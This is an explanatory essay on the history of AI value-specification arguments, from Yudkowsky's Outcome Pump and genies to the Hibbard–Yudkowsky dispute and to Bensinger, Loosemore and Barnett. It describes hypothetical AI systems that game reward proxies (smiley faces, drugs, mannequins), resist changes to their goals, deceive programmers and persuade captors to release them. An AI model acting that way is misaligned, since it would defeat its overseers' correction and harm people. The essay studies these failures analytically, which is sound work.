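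The pump has an Emergency Regret Button as a safeguard. Every wish carries a reset probability of nearly 1 for any future in which the user presses the button. But suppose the user reaches for the button and a burning beam falls on them before they can press it. The pump has no reason to reset that future, because the safeguard detects only a press of the button and not the user's regret.

### Why the patches run out

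Forbidding explosions doesn't make the wish safe. If the machine resets any future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume, your mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky parodies the project's style with a longer wish, which defines a mother as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half the wisher's genes, and asks for her to be outside the boundaries of the nearest burning building. The wish breaks off unfinished after forbidding three outcomes: exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting for someone to carry out her body after the fire.

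The patches keep failing because each one records a single judgment without the reasons behind it. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die and don't want that, not because they already had a rule against it. Yudkowsky compares patching to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering that 15 plus 15 is 30 and 15 plus 16 is 31, without giving it the rule for addition.

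A wish can still go wrong when it states the reason for the request instead of verdicts on particular outcomes. If you ask for your mother to be alive, she might survive with horrible burns. If you ask for her to be healthy as well, a giant purple monster might seize her and leave her traumatised, or a wormhole might drop her on a desert island away from everyone she knows. The rescue might also involve other losses. Most people would accept the death of the family dog, though they would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky also asks about the life of a convicted murderer and every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor. You might have an opinion on any of these, and you cannot tell in advance which opinions will be relevant to the rescue.

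He argues that people miss the danger because they never think of the plans they would hate. He cites biologists who expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that restrained their breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism instead.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," meaning the whole of the wisher's values. "Smaller" refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. He argues that a person's values have a finite description, but not necessarily a short one. In a much later comment, he guessed that the description's length was more than a hundred bits and less than a billion, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

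That leaves three kinds of genie:

- Genies that share the wisher's values. One can safely tell them "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", and even that is unnecessary.
- Genies for which no wish is safe. Yudkowsky puts the Outcome Pump here.
- Genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

In a similar joke in the webcomic *xkcd*, the character Black Hat keeps a log of wishes he makes on fallen eyelashes. On 5 February he wishes for unlimited eyelashes, and the next day he wishes that wish-granters had to follow the wisher's intent. The fan notes in explain xkcd's *1086* suggest that the first wish probably went painfully wrong.

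One commenter thought the essay slightly overstated what a safe wish must include. In the commenter's view, it needs to include only the values that matter more than the thing wished for. A wish for ice cream, for example, has to account for a stronger desire to stay slim but can leave out desires that matter less than the ice cream. The correction is fair, but it makes little difference in the burning building example, where a great many things could matter more than how far your mother has moved.

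### Malicious and literal genies

The project assumes a malicious genie, which looks for the reading that will hurt the wisher, while the essay assumes a literal genie, which has no malice but fulfils the words and ignores the intention behind them. The opening post of *Avoiding a monkey's-paw-type wishing scenario* makes much the same distinction, between malevolent wish-granters and those, such as aliens or an AI, that "simply don't view the world in the same way".

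A malicious genie has to know what the wisher wants, or it might grant the real wish by accident. A player in Fax Celestis's thread tested this by wishing for an iron spike in the eye. Eldan supplied one too small to feel or do any damage, and crowed, "You totally didn't get what you wanted!" The Outcome Pump, by contrast, has no information about what its user wants beyond the formula it has received.

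Ambiguity is a serious weakness against a malicious genie, but the wish in the burning building fails because of what the user left out. Distance from the centre is an exact quantity, and the pump measures it correctly. One commenter on the essay wanted a genie that understood a programming language, so as to instruct it without ambiguity. That would have stopped the trick with the playing cards, but it wouldn't help in the burning building, because the pump already takes formal input.

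Patches also help more against a literal genie than against a malicious one. If a wish has ten loopholes and the wisher closes nine, a malicious genie will use the tenth, while a literal genie will use it only if it happens to be a good way of satisfying the words. Closing nine may therefore remove most of the danger from a literal genie. Yudkowsky still thinks a powerful enough literal genie is unsafe, because a stronger search reaches stranger methods. A nuclear weapon would move the mother farther than a gas explosion, and throwing her out of the Solar System would move her farther still.

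A commenter called Jiro proposed asking a literal genie for its plan before letting it act. If the genie says the building will explode, the wisher can correct it. Jiro argued that a genie that left out exactly the detail that would have caused alarm would be malicious, not merely literal. MugaSofer objected that a superintelligence might use methods nobody could follow, and that a machine built to grant wishes may be unable to explain them. Jiro answered that the wisher only has to understand the result. The precaution is sensible when the genie can talk and the harm is easy to recognise, but the Outcome Pump can't talk. A separate dispute arose over whether a clever machine would know what the wisher meant and act on it.

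### A device that favours likely outcomes

The best objection to the essay is that the pump multiplies the chance each outcome already had, so ordinary events begin with an enormous advantage. One commenter asked how likely a nuclear bomb was compared with firefighters turning up. A commenter called Thomas later argued that only wishes for very improbable results are dangerous. He was thinking of quantilizers, proposed AI systems that choose at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of searching for the single best one. He wrote that even a 99 per cent reset probability would not blow up a building unless it was already likely to explode.

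Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on how the chance of escaping a reset grows with distance. Suppose that without the pump your mother has one chance in ten of a rescue that takes her 50 metres from the centre, and one in a million of an explosion that throws her 500 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to distance, the pump makes the explosion ten times as likely relative to rescue, but rescue is still 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. If that chance instead grows tenfold with every 50 metres, the explosion gains a factor of a billion and becomes 10,000 times as likely as rescue. Yudkowsky says only that the reset probability falls with distance, though his own money example uses the proportional scale.

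A gentle proportional scale is safer but weak. If your mother would otherwise stay inside, 10 metres from the centre, it leaves her there almost two times out of three. Thomas suggested a threshold instead, with no reset if she is more than 100 metres away after twenty minutes and a 99.9 per cent chance of one otherwise. If the rescuers can take her that far in that time, she is rescued about 99 times in 100, given the same starting chances. An explosion that throws her well past the threshold is no more likely to avoid a reset than a rescue that takes her just beyond it.

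Another commenter replied that the pump uses physical probabilities, which may differ greatly from a person's sense of what usually happens. Large events in the next few minutes may already be almost settled. If no firefighters are close enough, only extremely unlikely futures satisfy the wish, and the commenter thought those might well begin with a tiny disturbance that sets off an explosion. Somebody else thought tiny disturbances would more probably corrupt the pump's sensors or change a firefighter's mind. In that case, they added, the fault would lie in building a machine that draws from such a strange set of futures, not in the wish.

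Thomas's argument shows that "no wish is safe" is too strong for this device. A modest wish is fairly safe when a good outcome was already reasonably likely. He conceded that if a rescue was extremely unlikely, your mother might jump and somebody might carry her body away. Unfortunately, people are most likely to use the pump when ordinary help isn't coming.

Whether a wish is safe is a separate question from whether it is worth making. An early commenter hoped they would still use the pump, since their mother would otherwise burn and removing some of the bad outcomes might be an improvement. Someone replied that other people might be harmed. A dam bursting upriver could put out the fire and carry the mother away alive, then destroy a town ten miles downstream.

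### A device that changes as little as possible

Another suggested remedy for outcomes like the flooded town was to penalise side effects. Kawoomba proposed an AI whose first goal would be to learn about the world while disturbing it as little as possible. After a set time it would ask for new goals, and its makers could then tell it to do what they would most want. Kawoomba thought "minimal interference" would be easier to define than friendliness to humans.

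Yudkowsky replied that "affecting" the world was less simple than it looked, because every action moves some atoms and deciding which changes count depends on what people care about. Talking to people is the machine's purpose, but it also disturbs the world a great deal, so the designer would have to say which changes in people's minds are acceptable. When Kawoomba suggested allowing the machine only to fetch web pages, Yudkowsky answered, "You just lost the game." A request for a page can set off actions on the computer that receives it.

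Another commenter suggested that such a machine might destroy itself, or kill everyone at once to prevent the larger disturbances a future galactic civilization would cause. Or it might calculate that all its actions eventually affect the atoms in human bodies about equally, and ignore the restriction. Kawoomba accepted that the goal had pitfalls but still thought it was the easier one to write down. That may be so, but the proposal only postpones the hard part, because the machine has to start changing things once it has its new goals.

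### A device that waits for approval

Some commenters wanted the pump to rely on the wisher's own judgement, so that nobody had to write the values down. In one version, the pump resets time unless the user types in a long password, which the user will do only when satisfied. This makes the wish very short, but it doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the wisher's brain still supplies all the judgements that the wording leaves out.

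The weakness is that a password shows only that somebody typed it. Commenters thought of ways this could happen without a proper rescue: an odd kind of stroke, a stranger with a gun, or a brain that has spontaneously rewired itself to hate its mother. Like Thomas, the proposal's supporters argued that such events are much less likely than a proper rescue. That argument works for a pump that favours likely events, but it is less reassuring for an intelligent genie that can plan how to obtain the password. When somebody suggested telling the genie to earn the user's thanks without coercion, a commenter called Nick replied that defining coercion is itself a huge task. A ban on tampering with the brain except through the senses would still permit an extremely persuasive argument that the user doesn't really want their mother to live.

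One commenter doubted that a genie would be safe even if it had all of the wisher's own standards. People's judgements work tolerably well on the choices they are used to. Tastiness, for example, was a fair guide to healthy food until manufacturers could search a much larger range of products for whatever tasted best. A genie would search a far larger range still, and might find outcomes that people approve of but that lack something valuable that used to come with the things they liked.

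## Happiness as the goal: the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Wishes kept failing because somebody had to put human values into words. Bill Hibbard, the University of Wisconsin scientist who wrote to SL4 about reinforcement learning, thought a machine could learn those values by watching people. He wanted to build machines whose deepest goal was human happiness. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would eventually kill everyone. They argued on and off from 2002 to 2008, mostly by public email, and Hibbard kept copies on his university web pages.

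### The proposal

Hibbard set out the idea in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for *Computer Graphics*, whose readers were mostly interested in visualization. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. He rejected Asimov's laws because applying any law takes judgement, and he imagined a superintelligent lawyer hunting for loopholes.

His alternative started from the way animals learn. An animal repeats what brings food and avoids what brings pain, so a few basic values steer everything it learns later. The designer of a machine can choose those values, and Hibbard chose love, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and prosper. The design has three steps:

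1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.
3. Have the intelligent machines learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and use those predictions as values too.

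The first step uses *supervised learning*, in which people label examples and a program finds a rule that reproduces the labels. Nobody has to define happiness, so the design avoids the difficulty that critics of Asimov had found in the word "harm". The learned rule is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximized average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to act like a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. A machine that valued human company might force itself on people who wanted to be alone, like Greta Garbo. He thought it should therefore value company only when people wanted it, and should have no values in its own interest. He hoped voters would demand laws requiring this, just as they had demanded laws on cars and household chemicals.

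### Would the machine freeze its own goals?

Hibbard described the design on SL4 in December 2002, in a thread called "FAI and SSSM". Yudkowsky's main objection there concerned self-modification, not smiles. In a passage that Hibbard quoted back to him, Yudkowsky said that a simple system running on rewards would "short out" as soon as it could modify itself.

In his next message, Yudkowsky explained that the machine rates possible futures by its current goals, while its reward system changes those goals in response to events. If the machine leaves the reward system running, its future self will have somewhat different goals and will do things that the machine now rates lower. Deleting the reward system is therefore an improvement by its current standards, so the machine "flash-freezes itself". He thought this felt wrong to people because they treat a moral argument as evidence about something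 outside themselves, which their current goals could be wrong about.

Hibbard had answered the short version with his usual point that a competent learner has to simulate the world. Yudkowsky couldn't see how this helped, since he was already assuming a machine that could imagine the future.

An invented case illustrates the disagreement between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. A household robot earns reward when the family laughs, and it has learned to tell jokes. The family is getting tired of the jokes, and the reward system will soon push the robot towards cooking instead. If training has given the robot the goal of telling jokes, it will disconnect the reward system, because the change would mean fewer jokes. But if its goal is to please the family, it will keep the reward system, because it needs to know when jokes stop working.

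Hibbard assumed that the robot would want to please people. He accepted that it would defend its values, and considered this an advantage of the design. The robot would predict how any change to itself would affect human happiness and refuse harmful changes, which would lock it into serving people. He asked whether any sane mother would modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. He remarked that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran another mailing list, had raised the opposite objection, that the values might drift.

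Both men expected a self-modifying machine to protect its goals. They disagreed about which goals it would have by the time it began protecting them, and neither offered a way to find out. Hibbard's reassurance also has a drawback, because a machine that locks in good values will lock in mistaken ones too. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if happiness was not what people really wanted. Hibbard answered, "Getting what I want makes me happy." That stretches happiness to cover anything a person might want, which would be hard for a machine to read from a face. Hibbard conceded that programmers' errors were a major problem for any design, and he wanted people to move slowly as machines approached the point where they could dominate public debate.

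### Drugs and mannequins

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), Hibbard complained that the Singularity Institute's design rules relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy company could interpret them however it liked. He added that the rules did not specify what should guide a machine before it was intelligent enough to work out what friendliness meant. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was unfinished. He was less afraid of greedy builders than of builders who would get a definition wrong and produce a machine that did something they had never intended.

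Hibbard thought happiness signals could fill the gap because they were *grounded*, so a machine could detect them with its senses before it understood any language. He expected these simple values to grow into richer ones. He wrote that a baby begins by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and that these become a rich set of values about its mother as it learns about the world. Durant Schoon, another list member, asked why this would happen in a machine, and why it would happen in the right way. He warned that if the machine followed its goal literally without understanding the reason for it, tiny "bliss-bots" might invade everyone and adjust their serotonin.

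Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation precise enough to enforce, and Hibbard drafted one on 29 May. It would require any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, to have human happiness as its only initial reward. A recogniser trained by experts in human behaviour would measure that happiness from faces, voices and body language.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that a drug he called "euphoride" or quintillions of microscopic mannequins would satisfy the regulation. The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

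The invented scores below, out of ten, show how a recogniser can pass every test and still lead to disaster.

| Outcome | Recogniser's score | True welfare | Among the training examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are lonely and ill | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| People have friends, health and useful work | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| A drug keeps everybody smiling | 9 | 1 | No |
| Perfectly smiling mannequins have replaced everybody | 10 | 0 | No |

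The recogniser is exactly right on the training examples. A weak machine can bring about only the outcomes in the top two rows, so it chooses friends, health and work, and its makers see nothing wrong. A stronger machine with the same goal chooses the mannequins. These scores are averages per face. If the machine adds up the scores of all the faces instead, eight billion contented people score 64 billion, while a quintillion mannequins score over 150 million times as much.

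The example also shows what Hibbard would have needed. Let W be true welfare and R the recogniser's score, and suppose the two never differ by more than e points for any outcome the machine can bring about. If the machine chooses outcome x and the best outcome for people is b, then:

W(x) ≥ R(x) − e ≥ R(b) − e ≥ W(b) − 2e

The middle step holds because the machine picks whatever the recogniser scores highest. If the recogniser is never wrong by more than half a point, people end up at most one point worse off than they could be. So an imperfect recogniser can be safe, but only if the limit on its errors holds for everything the machine could bring about, including things nobody has ever seen. Tests on ordinary faces can't establish that. A machine searching for high scores is also likely to find cases that the recogniser scores too high.

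Hibbard replied the next morning that Yudkowsky was describing a crude reflex, not an intelligence. He said an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness goes with loneliness and drug addiction. He said he had such a simple value himself, the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also said Yudkowsky's objection would count against any value concrete enough for a machine to measure.

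This last point was a fair criticism of the Singularity Institute, which had no measurable goal of its own to offer. The argument about his wife is weaker. Hibbard presumably cared about her for many reasons besides the sound of her voice, while his regulation gave the machine only one source of reward. With a better model of the world, the machine would predict that friendship raises the score to 8 and mannequins raise it to 10. Four days earlier, Hibbard himself had written that "values and intelligence are independent" to show that a goal of human happiness would not limit how intelligent a machine could become. If so, greater intelligence gives the machine no reason to replace its goal with the one its makers meant.

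### The smiley faces

By 2005 Yudkowsky had published a new plan, Collective Volition, for a machine that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In it he mocked proposals like Hibbard's by imagining a system that tiles the universe with little smiley faces, instead of the earlier mannequins. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) pointed out that Yudkowsky also expected his own machine to recognise human screams, and didn't explain how it could read emotions reliably if other machines could not. Hibbard thought the plan resembled his own, except that he wanted the machine and humanity to keep influencing each other, while Yudkowsky wanted to compute an answer in advance.

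In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book that Nick Bostrom was editing. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had illustrated the proposal with a primitive neural network Hibbard had never suggested using, had assumed a machine that could not make distinctions "trivial to current humans", and had ignored Hibbard's later papers.

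Yudkowsky said that the editors wanted him to criticize named people, and that he had chosen Hibbard because the passage came from "a peer-reviewed AI journal", which overstates the standing of a column in *Computer Graphics*. He said Hibbard was picturing a machine that reads its instructions, notices that they have gone wrong and rejects them. Yudkowsky objected that "The AI *is* the code", so it has no separate standard by which to judge its own goal stupid. In his account, the AI can't make molecular smiley faces while it is young, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, an enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs its trainers' frowns.

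Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had confused two kinds of failure. He argued that if learning from rewards can't produce intelligence, the machine is no threat, and if it can, the machine will be able to recognise people. Hibbard (2006) was sharper in *Reply to AIRisk*, where he said that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face was a contradiction, and that the example showed a "preference for drama over reason".

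Yudkowsky answered that a machine can detect every difference between two things and still put them in the same class. Any computer can tell a picture of a smiley from a picture of a person, because the pixels differ, but nothing in the picture determines whether the smiley belongs with the "smile" examples. Suppose the training set has three human smiles on one side and various dogs, cats, boats and cars on the other. Both "human smiles only" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit those examples perfectly.

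Hibbard accepted the distinction and agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own. He then argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human, and that a machine that earns reward by agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. This is a much better defence than saying that a superintelligence wouldn't be fooled, because it describes how the machine could get the missing information.

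### The revised design

The appeal to consensus came from a revision Hibbard had already published in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), which replaced the fixed recogniser with two interacting sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first set recognises it. The machine's criteria for happiness can then change as people change.

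On 7 June 2006, Hibbard repudiated the hard-wiring he had proposed in 2001 and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version. In this version, the machine reads emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning how to do so. It models what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. It gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, so that it concentrates on the people who need help. It combines everyone's happiness, for instance by averaging, in a way that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce the population. It also counts the dead as maximally unhappy.

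Counting the dead in the average fixes the problem Hibbard noticed in 2001. If one person scores 8 and another scores 2, the average is 5. If the unhappy person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 8, but if that person still counts as 0, it falls to 4.

Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, thought the new version still had an obvious flaw, because the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on, much as in the online novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. Hibbard pointed to *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), where he had distinguished long-term life satisfaction from immediate pleasure. He said that people don't regard someone whose pleasure centres are permanently on as having a satisfied life, and that the machine would share their judgement. Powell replied that he would not do this because he cared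 about what people said they wanted, whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard said that what people say, and the whole way they live, is part of how they express happiness.

By now the proxy was far from smiles. The changes had brought it closer to what people value but made it harder to say exactly what the machine would measure. Yudkowsky compared the six conditions to rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. However, he had no finished alternative, and he admitted that he couldn't offhand think of a positive proposal in his earlier design, *Creating Friendly AI*, that he would still call correct. Hibbard said he would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article.

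### Magical categories

Yudkowsky took the argument to Overcoming Bias in August 2008 with *Magical Categories*, which began with the same 2001 passage and told the story of the army's neural network. In the story, researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 new photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said the story might not be true, and commenters who looked for its origin found many versions and no reliable source.

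He supported the story with a calculation. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images. A concept such as "smile" includes or excludes each image, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of that number. Each labelled image rules out half the remaining concepts. A teacher would have to label every possible image to single out one concept by labels alone. Any program that learns from fewer must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer some concepts to others, and that tendency may not favor the concept its teacher has in mind.

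The calculation proves that examples alone never determine a concept, but not that a good learner will usually choose the wrong one. People, for instance, learn what a smile is from rather few examples. Readers who returned to the post in 2024 disagreed about whether language models trained on human ratings had refuted it.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that the boundary of a concept can depend on what somebody wants the concept for. A person sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling. The same person, asked what a superintelligence should fill the galaxy with, would not count a painted face as a smile. New technology also creates cases that no earlier example covers. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had to consider that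 question.

Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect smile recogniser would not save the design, because the machine could fix real human faces into permanent smiles and copy them. He made a similar complaint about Hibbard's 2004 revision. A machine that seeks agreement might mass-produce things it would classify as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. The revision removes the fixed definition of happiness, but agreement is another proxy, and a powerful machine can get it without being right.

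Some commenters improved on the example. One thought smiley faces were among the stupidest illustrations Yudkowsky could have picked and preferred a drug in the water supply, apparently unaware that he had started with a drug in 2003. Another worried about a universe tiled with genuinely happy humans, because they thought identifying happiness was easier than deciding what to maximize. A third observed that a machine counting smiles would gain almost nothing from the few it got by pleasing its programmers, so its main reason to behave well early on would be to deceive them.

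The most awkward comment for Hibbard was that people still find a substitute rewarding when they know it is one. They look at photographs of their families, drink diet soda and watch *Friends*, knowing that the pixels aren't a baby, the drink isn't fruit juice and the characters aren't their friends.

Shane Legg, a machine-intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, partly agreed with both sides. He thought happy faces were "clearly too shallow" as a goal. But he considered the ability to form deep, reliable abstractions central to intelligence, so he thought a superintelligence would not confuse happy faces with happy people. It might still fill the world with happy faces deliberately, if they were its goal. Yudkowsky replied that this counted against Hibbard, because a machine rewarded for smiling faces would keep pursuing them even if it could distinguish them from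 happiness.

Legg and Yudkowsky then argued about whether such a machine would learn morality. Legg thought it could learn ethics from soap operas, political debates and ordinary conversation, just as he had learned from the story of Socrates that hemlock was poisonous without ever seeing the plant. Yudkowsky expected it to learn only what people believed to be right and what they could be talked into. If a man thinks his locked safe contains a diamond, someone can use that belief to manipulate him without knowing what is in the safe. Legg said he was claiming only that the machine would understand human morality as it stands, and that it might not adopt that morality as its goal. Participants in later threads argued at length about this difference between understanding morality and adopting it.

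### Where they stood in 2012

Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute invited Hibbard, by then an emeritus scientist, to a public exchange. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), the two agreed that advanced AI threatened humanity's survival, that a good result would take careful work, and that any summary of human values a person could write down would be inaccurate. Hibbard compared the problem to language, where rules written by generations of linguists had worked poorly in computers and statistical learning from real usage had worked better.

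Hibbard had also moved away from happiness as the whole goal. When Muehlhauser described a genie that fills the universe with tiny minds in endless loops of pleasure, Hibbard said that reasonable people would not value such a future, and that a machine with an accurate model of their values wouldn't either. He accepted that other researchers had found problems with agents rewarded by an outside signal. In his recent work, an agent instead calculated the value of an outcome from its model of the world. This answers part of the old objection because the agent no longer aims at the signal, but someone still has to put human values into the calculation.

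Muehlhauser made a concession too, generally agreeing that a machine capable of destroying humanity would be capable of learning human values, if "learn human values and maximize for them" was a coherent request. "But capability does not imply motivation," he wrote, and compared giving the first superintelligence the right goal to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

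Hibbard thought this too gloomy. He argued that every reasonable person ranks human extinction as the worst possible result, so a goal derived from human values should rule it out. But he saw difficulties in deriving such a goal, because people's preferences violate the laws of probability, change with experience and conflict with other people's. Some groups also want other groups dead, so designers might have to remove such wishes before combining the rest. Muehlhauser thought Hibbard had described the problem well but hadn't explained why it would be easier to solve than Muehlhauser feared.

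They still differed over what to worry about most. As in 2003, Hibbard most feared a machine that accurately learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else on their behalf. Muehlhauser shared this concern but was not sure which problem was harder.

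## Would a clever machine know what was meant, and would it care?

Stories about a goal gone wrong often met the same objection, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what people meant. Hibbard raised it against the molecular smiley faces scenario. In the comments on Yudkowsky's wishes essay, Jiro raised it against the story of a machine that kills people because somebody told it to make paperclips: "the AI is superintelligent; it has to know." Jiro thought this made the problem easy to fix, since the makers could program the machine to make paperclips "in the way that I mean".

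Kawoomba argued that a clever machine would know what was meant. Intelligence, on this view, is largely the ability to build accurate models, and a superintelligence that deals with people needs an accurate model of them whatever its aims, even if only to persuade them to release it from confinement. But Kawoomba added that none of this applies while the makers are still setting the goal.

Other commenters doubted that a wish always has a definite meaning. One commenter had proposed the wish "I wish for you to interpret my wishes how I interpret them." Others replied that people often have no interpretation until somebody asks, and that their answers may depend on the order of the questions. A later commenter thought this mattered less than it seemed. A genie might guess wrongly between 200 years of life with a 20 per cent chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21 per cent chance,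 but the wisher would hardly mind. The genie could easily predict the wisher's much stronger preference not to become an immortal fungal colony.

One commenter objected to Jiro's proposed fix on different grounds, arguing that even if the machine will one day know what its makers mean, they may not know how to make it act on that knowledge. The commenter imagined the machine explaining that its makers had programmed it to run a procedure called doWhatYouMean(), "which doesn't actually do what you mean".

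### Three claims in one objection

The objection runs together three claims:

1. The machine can predict what people want.
2. The machine's goal refers to what people want.
3. The machine's builders know how to give it a goal that refers to what people want.

Kawoomba described a machine built to stop cancer. It works out that people want this to live longer, but it uses its excellent understanding of them to plan, and stops cancer by wiping out humanity. The invented figures below show how it could understand people so well and still do this.

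| Plan | Predicted cancer cases in 30 years | Predicted human approval, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with present treatments | 20 million | 5 |
| Develop a cheap cure | 1 million | 10 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 |

The machine needs the approval figures to predict who will try to stop it. But its goal is to have as few cases as possible, so it chooses the plan that leaves none, and better predictions would not change that choice. Its builders could have told it to choose by approval, and then it would have developed the cure. But they would have needed to do that at the start, and a machine that seeks approval may find other ways of getting it, as Yudkowsky had told Hibbard.

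### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI's staff, cited Jiro's comment in his September 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. The essay opens with a man who summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. Bensinger argued that the machine understood the wish but did not have the goal of doing what the man meant. He was answering the usual objection that such a disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the man and powerful enough to help him, and nobody had built it to hate him.

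His main argument was that builders write the goal into an early version of the machine, which he called the seed, when it is too simple to understand them. The superintelligence that grows from the seed will understand them perfectly, but it will already be acting on that goal. The builders can't go back and ask it how they should have written the seed.

The builders might try telling the seed AI to replace its goal once it is clever enough to understand friendliness. Bensinger replied that this instruction also has to be written in code. The seed needs a test for friendliness, and if the test is slightly wrong, the machine will turn itself into something slightly different from what its builders wanted, which he thought could be fatal.

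Bensinger also doubted that "do what I mean" would be easier to program than human values. Meaning might be thousands of separate problems, and language might be messier than ethics. A machine that understood a command could still carry it out in a way the speaker would hate, unless it also cared about the aims the speaker hadn't mentioned. But he accepted that anyone who found the code to make a machine care about its programmers' true intentions would have solved the problem. He and his critics disagreed about how hard that code would be to find.

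### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

One of those critics was the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. Bensinger quoted his example of a machine that tries to maximize human pleasure by putting everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that a machine too confused to see that the drip wasn't what people meant would also fail to realize that a million amps would burn out its circuits, and so would "never have become powerful in the first place."

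Bensinger's distinction answers this version, because his machine isn't confused. Loosemore argued in a later paper that a machine that knows what was meant and doesn't care is incoherent. Such a machine concludes that it should install the drips, while knowing that this contradicts everything people have said about what the instruction was for. A sensible reasoner would take such a large contradiction as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. To go ahead anyway, the machine must treat its own conclusions as beyond error, an assumption Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. If it reasoned that way about everything, it would make too many mistakes to be a threat.

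A reply in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* denies that Yudkowsky assumed this. On this account, the machine listens to the protests, changes its beliefs and understands that its programmers now consider its goal a mistake. It still installs the drips, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers meant.

Whether Loosemore is right depends on how the machine stores its goal. If it stores the sentence "maximize human pleasure" and aims to do whatever the sentence means, the drip is a mistake by the machine's own standard, and a competent machine should notice. If it instead stores a formula that gives a high number for dopamine in human brains, there is no sentence for it to misread, and the protests don't reveal any error in its calculations. Loosemore's argument works only if the machine stores the sentence, and he had not shown that builders would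 be able to make it do so.

A commenter called Juno_Watt defended the sentence in a long exchange with Bensinger. In this design the machine has two goals, to understand English and to obey the directive "be friendly to humans". Its makers don't have to define friendliness, because the machine learns the word along with the rest of the language. They can also test its understanding as it learns. Juno_Watt pointed out that people use smiles and statements of approval to learn what makes others happy.

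Bensinger said a superintelligence could seize control of the smiles and approval. When Juno_Watt asked why humans don't do that, he answered that humans don't use smiles as their criterion for deciding what to do. That is true, but it was also true of Juno_Watt's machine, which treated smiles as evidence about what "friendly" means. A better objection is that someone would have to write code for "obey" too, and in 2013 nobody could write it for either goal. The argument stopped when another user told them to continue it on Bensinger's blog.

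### Barnett reopens the question

Ten years later, ordinary people could type a request in English and get roughly what they meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares more optimistic. He did not claim that they had predicted AI would fail to understand human values, or that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, cared about those values.

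Barnett's argument concerned a task between understanding human values and caring about them, which MIRI called value identification. A machine can understand human values without reporting them truthfully. Solving value identification requires a function that openly gives the value of any outcome, so that a builder could use it as another machine's goal. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function. When asked about an outcome, it could classify it as good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person, and it generally carried out the intention behind an instruction.

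Barnett supported his reading of MIRI's position with a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said that most of the critical work was in designing a good way for a machine to learn values and in properly connecting the result to the part that acts. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected trouble with both.

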